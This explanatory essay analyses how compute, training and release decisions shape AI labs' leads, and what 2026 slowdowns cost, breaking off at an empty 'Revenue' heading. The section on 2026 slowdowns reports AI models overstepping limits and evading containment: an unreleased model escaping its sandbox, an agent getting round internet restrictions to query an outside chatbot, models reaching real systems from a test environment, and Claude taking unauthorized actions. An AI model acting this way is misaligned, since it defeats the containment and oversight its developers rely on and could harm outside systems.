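xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, has an estimated 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes it as the largest AI data centre in the world. By electrical power it is second, with 946 megawatts to the 1,037 of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 has chips that do more computing per megawatt. (Epoch expects about a fifth of its power estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so a 10% gap means little.) Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index in November, and xAI had none of them.

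The comparison is a little unfair to xAI. Colossus 2 reached its present size only in June, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor among its users. xAI also had the least computing power of the five developers at the end of 2025. Anthropic is a better example. Its Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2026, although OpenAI had ended 2025 with nearly one and a half times Anthropic's computing power.

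More training compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, beat its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, even though GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on the later stages. Researchers then found ways to make the later stages, especially reinforcement learning, much more productive. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its rough example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would now need only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million,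 so OpenAI could do much more later training and still spend less than before.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on large models are slow and expensive, and good training tasks take time to design. Epoch thinks that competition, particularly from Anthropic's coding models, pushed OpenAI to put as much later training as it could into a smaller model instead.

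GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on all research and training compute was expected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rival that saw only the size of the final run would underestimate the compute it needed to copy the result.

Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would reverse the fall, but there seems to be no public estimate of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026. Estimates for earlier models can differ tenfold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a claim that xAI had completed a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, while other estimates put it closer to 10<sup>26</sup>. So we can't say who leads on this measure.

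The largest sites could now perform either amount of computation quickly. Colossus 2 has a peak speed of 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. If all its chips trained one model at a third of that speed, they would complete 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 16 days. How much computation a company uses for one run therefore depends heavily on what else it wants to do with its chips.

### What is left for research

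The computing power left for research is

total capacity × (1 − share used to serve customers).

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Half of its capacity at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training that year, and would have matched OpenAI's research capacity at 73%. A company with less computing power and fewer customers can therefore do as much research as a larger rival.

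Google DeepMind may have led on this measure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports a cost category that consists mostly of shared AI research. Epoch infers from it that DeepMind used about a million H100-equivalents for research. The evidence is weak because the category also includes some legal and staff costs and doesn't show how much was spent on chips.

Most of this research capacity goes to experiments rather than final training runs. This was true of OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Epoch sees the same pattern at other developers. A company can move some chips between research and serving customers much faster than it can buy new ones, but it can't reassign every chip that runs its models. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, for example, OpenAI may not control the hardware and so may not be able to use it for research.

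### Why the lead changes slowly

Developers commit to chips, power and buildings years ahead. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one large project for Anthropic, which is leasing more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for five years. The chips will arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Five new sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity will house the equipment, and the first lease at one of them, Lake Mariner, lasts ten years. Each site needs permits and a large power connection, which developers can't always get quickly even if they have the money.

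Colossus 2 was built quickly, but it still took about 16 months to go from land clearing in February 2025 to its present size in June 2026. Its first chips were running in October 2025. The biggest sites under construction, such as Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should be complete in 2028. Long contracts also delay most of the effect of a decision to buy fewer chips.

There is no like-for-like ranking of contracted capacity. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives Anthropic's total in dollars. We can't convert dollars to gigawatts without knowing how long the deals last and what they include.

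Growth in spending gives a rough idea of how long OpenAI's present lead could last. Epoch finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If capacity grows at the same rates, Anthropic will catch up after

log(1.74 / 1.19) / log(4 / 3) ≈ 1.3 years,

or in about April 2027. The forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each suggest that it could happen a few months earlier. Either way, OpenAI will have kept its lead over Anthropic for at least a year after the end of 2025, compared with a median of about seven weeks for a model in first place on Epoch's capabilities index.

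A company that needs more computing power quickly can rent chips that are already installed. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's older site, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Such deals can change how companies rank within weeks, but they depend on another owner having chips to spare.

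They are also expensive. Google's agreement with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for what Epoch estimates is about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or about $4.50 an hour each. Epoch assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 an hour on long contracts in 2025.

### A strong model without enough chips

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its computing power didn't keep up, and during the outages that spring customers couldn't always use one of the best models in the world.

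In an April memo to investors reported by Quartz (2026), OpenAI argued that Anthropic's earlier caution about buying compute "looks less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive." OpenAI was competing for the same investors, but Anthropic's rush to find more capacity supports the basic point. The whole industry was short of chips at the time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) noted that even record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, and the hourly price of renting a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, rose by about 30% in the early months of the year.

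The memo also cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who suggested that Anthropic may have limited Mythos to a few partners because it lacked the computing capacity for a general release. If he was right, part of the delay came from that shortage rather than a choice to slow down. Outsiders can't easily tell the two causes apart.

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX relieved its chip shortage for $1.25 billion a month until 2029, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year to Keep Claude Alive* (2026). xAI had chips it could rent out to Anthropic, which had a stronger model but too few chips.

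### Can China match the deployment as well as the score?

Lennart Heim makes a similar argument about countries in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He compares computing power to factory equipment. A country with few production lines can still make one excellent product by concentrating its equipment on it, but it can't produce as much, try as many new designs or support as many competing firms as a country with more lines. China can therefore match an American model's benchmark score even if it lacks the compute to deploy its own model as widely.

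Heim also imagines AI systems as remote employees. The number a country can employ is roughly

computing power for running models / computing power per AI worker.

With ten times as much compute as China, the United States could employ ten times as many workers of the same kind. There is some doubt about the size of the advantage, because the text puts it at roughly ten times, but the accompanying chart gives the United States 77% of the world's compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4.

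More recent figures support Heim's view that the gap is large. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of 16 to 1, which is higher than his but compares top developers rather than whole countries. Individual sites differ by almost as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2. It also has only about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. That inefficiency is less of a problem because China has plenty of electricity, but China still needs far more chips.

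China's domestic chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two puts Nvidia's output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

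The think tank CEPA mentions a more optimistic estimate for China, that Huawei could meet half of the country's compute demand by 2028. Both estimates could be right, because half of Chinese demand may be very small compared with American supply.

Imports could increase China's computing power faster. Epoch counts Nvidia's H200 as one H100-equivalent, so the 890,000 that American rules might allow China to buy would equal three-quarters of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. But Ostrovsky reports that Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips, so permission to sell them doesn't guarantee they will arrive.

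Heim's argument is weaker when AI workers differ in how much compute they need. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. A country with a tenth of the compute could employ as many workers if each needed a tenth as much. But American companies can run the efficient models too, so China would gain an advantage only if its cheaper workers were good enough for most jobs and the United States kept paying for expensive ones.

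Chinese developers also don't need Chinese chips to reach users abroad, because their open-weight models can run on American hardware. The shortage of compute limits how much AI China can run at home and sell as a service, but it doesn't put the same limit on how widely people use Chinese models.

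## If a company slows one activity, which leads does it lose, and when?

A company that delays training loses part of its lead in unreleased models within months, but public rankings don't change until the model would have come out. A company that holds back a finished model keeps its internal lead but can lose first place in the public rankings. Buying fewer chips takes the longest to have an effect, usually a year or more.

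### How one lead turns into another

A company turns compute into a model through a training run. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic tells investors a run may take weeks or months and that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". A failed run can therefore set a company back as much as a voluntary delay.

The finished model can start helping with research straight away. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said he thought the most serious limit on this help was experiments, because large ones take weeks or months and better ideas don't make them run faster. Changes to a model's instructions or harness take less time because they don't require retraining.

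Companies release their best models weeks to months after they start using them internally, according to Fist and Khan of the think tank IFP. Revenue follows quickly. For example, Anthropic earned over 80% of its third-quarter revenue from models less than six months old. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive (The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*).

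Turning revenue into more compute takes longest. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. But The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* explains that the company has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. Renting is quicker. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expected to have all the capacity from its SpaceX agreements by December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month.

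Together, these delays add up to very roughly one and a half to three years for a company to turn new chips into a model, the model into revenue, and the revenue into more chips. A model that speeds up research can improve the next model within months. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this shorter loop the core of its business plan. A pause of a few weeks is likely to affect research long before it affects how many chips a company can afford.

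### Five activities a company can slow

| Activity | Lead affected first | When | Leads affected later | Can the company recover the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | Unreleased models | When the run would have finished, often months later | Benchmarks, agents and revenue, from the missed release date | Partly, if it finds better methods while it waits |
| Reinforcement learning | Unreleased models, especially as agents | Within days or weeks | Public agent results and revenue, at the next release | Often, if it prepares tasks and experiments during the pause |
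| Use of a new model for capability research | The next unreleased model | Research slows at once, and the next model arrives later | Benchmarks, agents and revenue, when that model comes out | Partly, but every new model brings a new loss |
| General release | Public benchmarks and agents, and revenue | Sales suffer at once, and rank when a rival releases an equal model | Compute, if the lost income is large | Rank on the day of release, but few of the lost sales |
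| Chip purchases | Compute | After a year or more, when existing orders run out | Research, model quality and service to customers | Slowly, or quickly by renting at a high price |

### Delaying a training run

A hypothetical Lab A finishes each model 13 weeks before Lab B finishes an equally good one. Lab A's next model needs 12 weeks of pretraining, 6 of reinforcement learning and 8 of testing, so the lab would normally release it in week 26. Lab B works at the same speed and will release an equally good model in week 39.

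Now Lab A starts pretraining six weeks late. While it waits, it runs smaller experiments and finds improvements that shorten the training run by two weeks. Its remaining lead is

13 − (6 − 2) = 9 weeks.

The public rankings don't change before week 26, because Lab A wouldn't have released the model earlier. The model comes out in week 30, so Lab A has the better product for nine weeks instead of 13.

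Recovering two weeks is possible, but a little optimistic if algorithms are still improving at the older rate. Davidson cites an Epoch AI estimate that training algorithms had improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about two and a half times. Six weeks of progress at that rate would make training 11% more efficient and save 1.2 weeks of a 12-week run. If progress is now twice as fast, the saving is 2.3 weeks. The saving is real only if Lab A couldn't have added the improvements after the original run had started.

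Lab A may recover the other four weeks with its next model if that model doesn't depend on the late one and can start training on its original date. But if both runs need the same chips, the second will start late too. During the delay, Lab A can use the idle chips to serve customers or to give an older model more reinforcement learning, so its products may improve.

A pause in reinforcement learning usually has an effect sooner, because that stage comes closer to release. If Lab A stops for two weeks in the middle of it, the model comes out two weeks late and the lead falls to 11 weeks. The same pause doesn't delay the model if pretraining still has two weeks to run. Lab A can also keep improving its agents through better instructions and harnesses. Davidson and his colleagues found that a single improvement to instructions, harnesses or fine-tuning could help in a particular domain more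 than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

### Holding back a finished model

Suppose instead that Lab A trains and tests its model on time but then holds it back for 17 weeks. Lab B finishes testing an equal model 13 weeks after Lab A and releases it at once. Lab A's lead in public is then

13 − 17 = −4 weeks.

Lab B has the best public model for four weeks, although Lab A is still 13 weeks ahead internally. If Lab B also held its model back, for five weeks, Lab A would release a week before Lab B.

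Lab A keeps its internal lead because it still uses the model for its own research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a chosen level of capability. Holding the model back from customers can prevent misuse, but it isn't pacing under that definition because the next model arrives just as soon.

Lab A can return to first place the day it releases the model, but by then it may have to charge less. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of AI text processing fell 97% from the end of 2024 to October 2026. A steady fall of that size would cut prices almost in half every 17 weeks. The best models probably lose value more slowly, since Anthropic cut its Opus prices by only 20% in September.

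Lab A may also lose some customers because of the hold. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of 6 to 12 months, while switching costs last much longer. If that is right, few of the customers who have built Lab A's model into their own systems would leave because it was behind for four weeks.

Other customers can switch to other models before the hold ends. On Vercel, a platform for developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there that month.

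### Waiting before a new model does research

A waiting period stops a company from using a new model for capability research for a set number of days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait in November 2026, and Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Researchers keep using the old model during the wait, so the company loses less time than the wait lasts.

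Let *d* be the length of the wait in days, and let *u* be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. We can count research in days of work at the old speed. During the wait, Lab A does *d* days' worth of work. With the new model it would have done *ud*, so it ends the wait with a shortfall of (*u* − 1)*d*. It then works at speed *u* and needs

loss = (*u* − 1)*d* / *u* = *d*(1 − 1/*u*)

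days to make up the shortfall. The next model arrives that much later. However good the new model is, the loss can't exceed *d*.

| Waiting period | Loss at *u* = 1.2 | Lead left from 13 weeks | Loss at *u* = 2 | Lead left from 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 12.7 weeks | 7 days | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 10 days | 11.6 weeks | 30 days | 8.7 weeks |
| 90 days | 15 days | 10.9 weeks | 45 days | 6.6 weeks |

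The table assumes that only Lab A waits. If a law made Lab B wait just as long, and Lab B's new model were as useful as Lab A's, both labs would lose the same amount of time and the lead would stay at 13 weeks.

It's easy to set *u* too high, because the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic spans several generations of models. If three generations had contributed equally to AI's estimated share of that speed-up, a factor of about 1.7, each would have multiplied the speed by the cube root of 1.7, or roughly 1.2.

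Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain with the newest internal model as with Mythos 5, which suggests a higher figure. If the whole company had sped up in the same proportion, *u* would be 2. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

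The amount of code staff write is also a poor guide to *u*. Anthropic said that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, calculates that if the code is as good and concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, his figure compares working with agents to working without them, whereas a lab in a waiting period still has its old agents.

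The formula also assumes that *u* is constant, applies from the first day and covers the whole path to the next model, including time spent waiting for experiments. If the new model doubles the speed of tasks that take up half of that path and leaves the rest unchanged, then

*u* = 1 / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 1.33,

and a 90-day wait costs 22.5 days instead of 45. The cost also falls if researchers use the wait to prepare experiments for the new model, or if the lab would have spent those days on safety checks anyway.

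Exempting safety work, as Anthropic does, changes the result less. In a sample week in July, the company devoted 12% of the computing power for its AI-driven research to safety, The Indian Express reports. A wait then would have covered most of the remaining 88%. But the company decides which work counts as capability research, as Tech Trenches points out. With a broad definition of safety work, the company would give up less by waiting, and the wait would be less useful.

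### Buying fewer chips

A company that stops ordering chips can keep receiving them for years. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has made at least $417 billion in commitments since late 2025 that it must pay whatever happens to its business. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs until April 2036.

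Once the existing orders run out, the loss can be large because compute has been growing so fast. Suppose that Lab A's capacity would have tripled in a year, roughly the growth of OpenAI's compute spending. If all its orders slip by six months, at the end of the year it will have

1 / √3 ≈ 58%

of the capacity it planned. It would have to run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers or train a smaller model.

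Buying fewer chips is also more likely than the other four slowdowns to speed up a rival. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that it competes for them with some of the world's largest technology companies, many of which have far more money. If Lab A gives up an order, Lab B may take it, and Lab A can't undo that by ordering again.

### Rivals, staff and lost income

In the examples so far, Lab B keeps to its own schedule whatever Lab A does. But a follower that learns from the leader's models may slow down when the leader does. If a four-week delay at Lab A leaves Lab B with less to copy and delays it by one week, Lab A loses only three weeks of its lead.

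A release hold could even lengthen the internal lead. Suppose Lab B needs three more weeks to finish its model because it can't study Lab A's. It then finishes 16 weeks behind Lab A instead of 13, and Lab B's public lead shrinks from four weeks to one. This helps explain why Amodei wants measures against the unauthorised use of models to train rival ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these measures along with stronger protection against theft.

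Theft could wipe out an internal lead overnight, so delaying to improve security may offset some of the lead that the delay uses up. In the pretraining example, Lab A gives up four of its 13 weeks. If better security removed all risk of theft by Lab B, and theft would have erased Lab A's whole lead, the delay would increase Lab A's expected lead if the risk had been above 4/13, or about 31%. That threshold is high, but it doesn't account for the harm that a stolen model could do.

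Rivals can also learn from what a company publishes about its methods, which is partly why Anthropic redacted METR's report. Employees who leave can take the same knowledge with them. The data METR received attributed progress to particular employees, according to thezvi, so losing a few key people could matter a lot.

It is unclear whether a slowdown makes people more likely to leave. Some researchers want to work at the fastest company, while others prefer the most careful one. Mowshowitz suspects that some of Anthropic's recruits may cite its responsible practices as their reason for joining only to show that they would fit in. If so, slowing down would attract fewer people to Anthropic than recruits' answers suggest.

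Lost revenue can reduce a lab's compute later, but a short loss would have little effect on a well-funded company. Suppose a release hold cost Anthropic 10% of its third-quarter revenue, or $1.7 billion. If it would have spent 55% of that on compute, as it did with its revenue in the first half of the year, its compute budget would lose about $0.9 billion. Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion, so it could easily cover the shortfall. A lab with less cash, or one whose sales stayed low for years, might have to give up chips. Investors might also be less willing to lend to a company that had lost first place.

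### When a loss stays fixed and when it grows

A single delay sets a lab back by a fixed amount of time if it doesn't change the lab's later speed. A year after losing four weeks, Lab A is still four weeks behind where it would have been, even if each new model speeds up research on the next one, because all the later steps happen four weeks late.

Measured in capability, though, the same loss grows if progress speeds up, just as an internal lead does. Davidson's talk gives a simple example of how research could speed up or slow down. One AI worker writes three research papers in three months. The ideas in them double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two workers. These two workers finish the next doubling in two months if it takes four papers, or in four months if it takes eight. The table continues both patterns for one more step and adds how much progress a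 company would lose from a one-month delay.

| Doubling | Time needed if progress speeds up | Cost of a one-month delay | Time needed if progress slows down | Cost of a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 months | 0.33 of a doubling | 3 months | 0.33 of a doubling |
| Second | 2 months | 0.50 | 4 months | 0.25 |
| Third | 1.3 months | 0.75 | 5.3 months | 0.19 |

The delay is one month in every row, but the capability gap it represents keeps growing if research is speeding up and keeps shrinking if research is slowing down. Davidson considered the historical evidence borderline between the two.

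A loss also grows in weeks if the company repeats the delay. A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so a 90-day wait at *u* = 2 costs Lab A 45 days for the first model and another 45 for the second. After two models, it has used up 90 of the 91 days in its original 13-week lead. If new models arrive more than 90 days apart, the total loss after *n* of them is

*n* × *d*(1 − 1/*u*).

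If new models arrive less than 90 days apart, each is ready before the previous one's waiting period ends, and the formula no longer works. Lab A then always does its research with a model that is at least 90 days old. A waiting period therefore slows Lab A's research only slightly while each model adds little to research speed, but much more once models improve quickly. This fits Amodei's stated purpose for speed limits, which is to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

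The loss in weeks also grows if the slowdown permanently lowers the lab's speed, for example because it has fewer chips or lost important staff. A lab that works 5% more slowly while its rival keeps its old speed loses another 2.6 weeks every year. If Lab A had nine weeks of lead left after its pretraining delay, Lab B would catch up in about three and a half years, even if Lab A never paused again.

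## What did the slowdowns of 2026 cost the companies that made them?

Of the slowdowns of 2026, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months probably lost the most ground. Amodei thinks it used up much of a lead of several months. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training, shelved a model and moved engineers to security work. Those interruptions were mostly shorter, and we can't confidently attribute a loss in any published ranking, revenue figure or share price to them.

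### What each company stopped

| Slowdown | What stopped | How long | Who disclosed it | Lead it could affect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | General release | About four months, February to June | Anthropic | Public benchmarks and revenue |
| Claude Fable 5 | Access to a model already on sale | About 18 days, from June | Press reports | Use and revenue |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Riskier reinforcement learning, some cyber tests, new product features | Several weeks | Anthropic, 31 August | Unreleased models, and products |
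| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI, 18 August | Unreleased models, especially agents |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The start of the run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | Unreleased models |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI | Unreleased models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | General release, planned for October | Shelved | Press reports, 28 September | Public benchmarks and revenue |
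| Anthropic's next base model | Pretraining | At least six weeks, November to January | Prospectus in October, Amodei in November | Unreleased models |
| Some newer Anthropic models | General release | Until filters against misuse improve | Amodei, 30 November | Public benchmarks and revenue |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Capability research with each new frontier model | 14 days per model | Amodei, 30 November | The next unreleased model |

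Amodei explained the Mythos decision in an October post on X, replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had accused Anthropic of caring most about building superintelligence first. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February, before its safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. It let a few partners use the model to strengthen their defences and opened it to the public in June. Tech Trenches notes that, despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

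The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is different because the government seems to have forced it. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns without defining them. A suspension takes away a product customers already use, so it may drive them to a rival faster than a late release would. The suspension is therefore a poor guide to what a company loses by choosing to slow down.

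Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pause in August came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling." OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

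The September pause began after an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

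Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents with agents. An error in a cyber security test had left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic then suspended some of its cyber tests and its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Amodei described the delay to pretraining in November as a precaution, and it followed no incident. He said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

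Both companies also took people off other work, which the length of a training pause doesn't measure. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. They could go back only after their teams met set security criteria. In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Fewer engineers on products means fewer new features, so a company could lose customers from this kind of slowdown even if its models stay just as good.

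A company can withhold a model without slowing its development of new ones, though. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release Model 2, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Keeping Model 2 from customers may have cost Anthropic some sales, but by November the company had trained two successors.

### What the companies think they lost

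Amodei's estimate for Mythos is the most specific that either company has given, but he didn't name the rival or say how many months "several" meant. Anthropic would have spent some of those four months on testing anyway. If testing normally takes one to two months, the extra delay was two to three months. That would cut a five-month public lead over the nearest rival to two to three months. This is a big loss, but it affects only the lead in models on sale, because Anthropic's own researchers could keep using Mythos.

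Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list came at a substantial cost. But he thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other reasons, some of them not obvious to the public. For Mythos, one reason may have been a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to everyone in the spring, a release would have earned less than the demand suggests, so waiting also cost less.

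Constantin (*I take responsibility*, 2026) reports that Amodei also counted Anthropic's refusal to serve firms under Chinese control among its sacrifices. In his November essay, Amodei claims more generally that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but he gives no figure.

He calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the whole delay carries through to the finished model, it would use up almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over China. The 14-day wait adds a much shorter delay of two to seven days per model, if the new model makes research 1.2 to 2 times as fast.

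OpenAI has been less specific about the costs. In September, Altman acknowledged that monitoring and "safety cases", the written arguments OpenAI now prepares before major reinforcement learning runs, have real costs. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes his conclusion that "pacing will be well worth this cost". He wrote that pacing didn't mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, likewise calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

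Anthropic's prospectus warns that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that safety measures may affect revenue growth and business results. These warnings are weak evidence of an actual loss, because companies have good reason to list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves if something goes wrong later. The filing gives no probability or amount for this risk. Anthropic also published it in October, before training was originally due to start in November, so the company had not yet lost any training time to the delay.

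These statements leave out what the companies got in return. According to 凤凰网, Amodei argues that the four months gave many businesses time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities. Mathur cites more than 18,000 security problems that Anthropic found and fixed in its own systems, and new computing clusters designed to make its models harder to steal. Some of that work protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

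### Rankings and releases

To measure the cost of a slowdown, we would need to know

cost = lead the company would have had − lead it has.

Nobody can observe the lead a company would have had if it hadn't slowed down. The best we can do is look for changes too large or too well timed to have another likely cause.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos comes closest to showing that a slowdown lost a company time in first place. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, by four points on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic already had Mythos, which later did better than Opus 4.6 on METR's long tasks. A general release in the spring might well have put Anthropic back in front, but it regained first place only in June, with Fable 5. The public ranking differed from the internal one because the leader held its model for longer.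 We can't tell how many weeks in first place Anthropic gave up, because OpenAI or Google might have responded to an earlier release by releasing their own models sooner.

The other slowdowns are too short to show up clearly in an index. Epoch's best score has been rising by roughly 15 to 24 points a year, so we can convert each delay into points:

| Delay | Progress at the frontier in that time |
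|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.5 to 0.7 points |
| Two weeks | 0.6 to 0.9 points |
| Six weeks | 1.7 to 2.8 points |
| Four months | 5 to 8 points |

A model released two weeks late would therefore miss less than a point of progress, and a new model's score can easily be off by that much. Even a model released six weeks late would miss only a little more than the two-point lead GPT-6 Astra had in September.

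First place also changes often without any slowdown, about once every seven weeks on Epoch's index. If the changes come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 24% in any two weeks and 57% in any six. A new leader shortly after a pause is therefore weak evidence that the pause caused the change.

Neither company stopped releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after it announced the August pause. The same week, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos. They cost less and refused fewer legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), while OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. There is no obvious gap in these releases, though some of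 the models might have been better or come out earlier without the summer pause.

The gap at OpenAI is clearer. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, arrived on 17 November. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship, depending on the planned day. When Artificial Analysis revised its index on 27 October, Astra was one point behind Opus 5.5, so a slightly better Astra could have taken first place. It might have led for only a day, though, because Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead next. OpenAI still had new mid-range models to sell during the wait.

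People outside the companies can also be wrong about who is slowing down. In mid-August an analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic alone declined to pause, this would "most likely propel them to reach AGI first" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration, but by late November Meta had no model in the top three on the Artificial Analysis index.

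### Revenue

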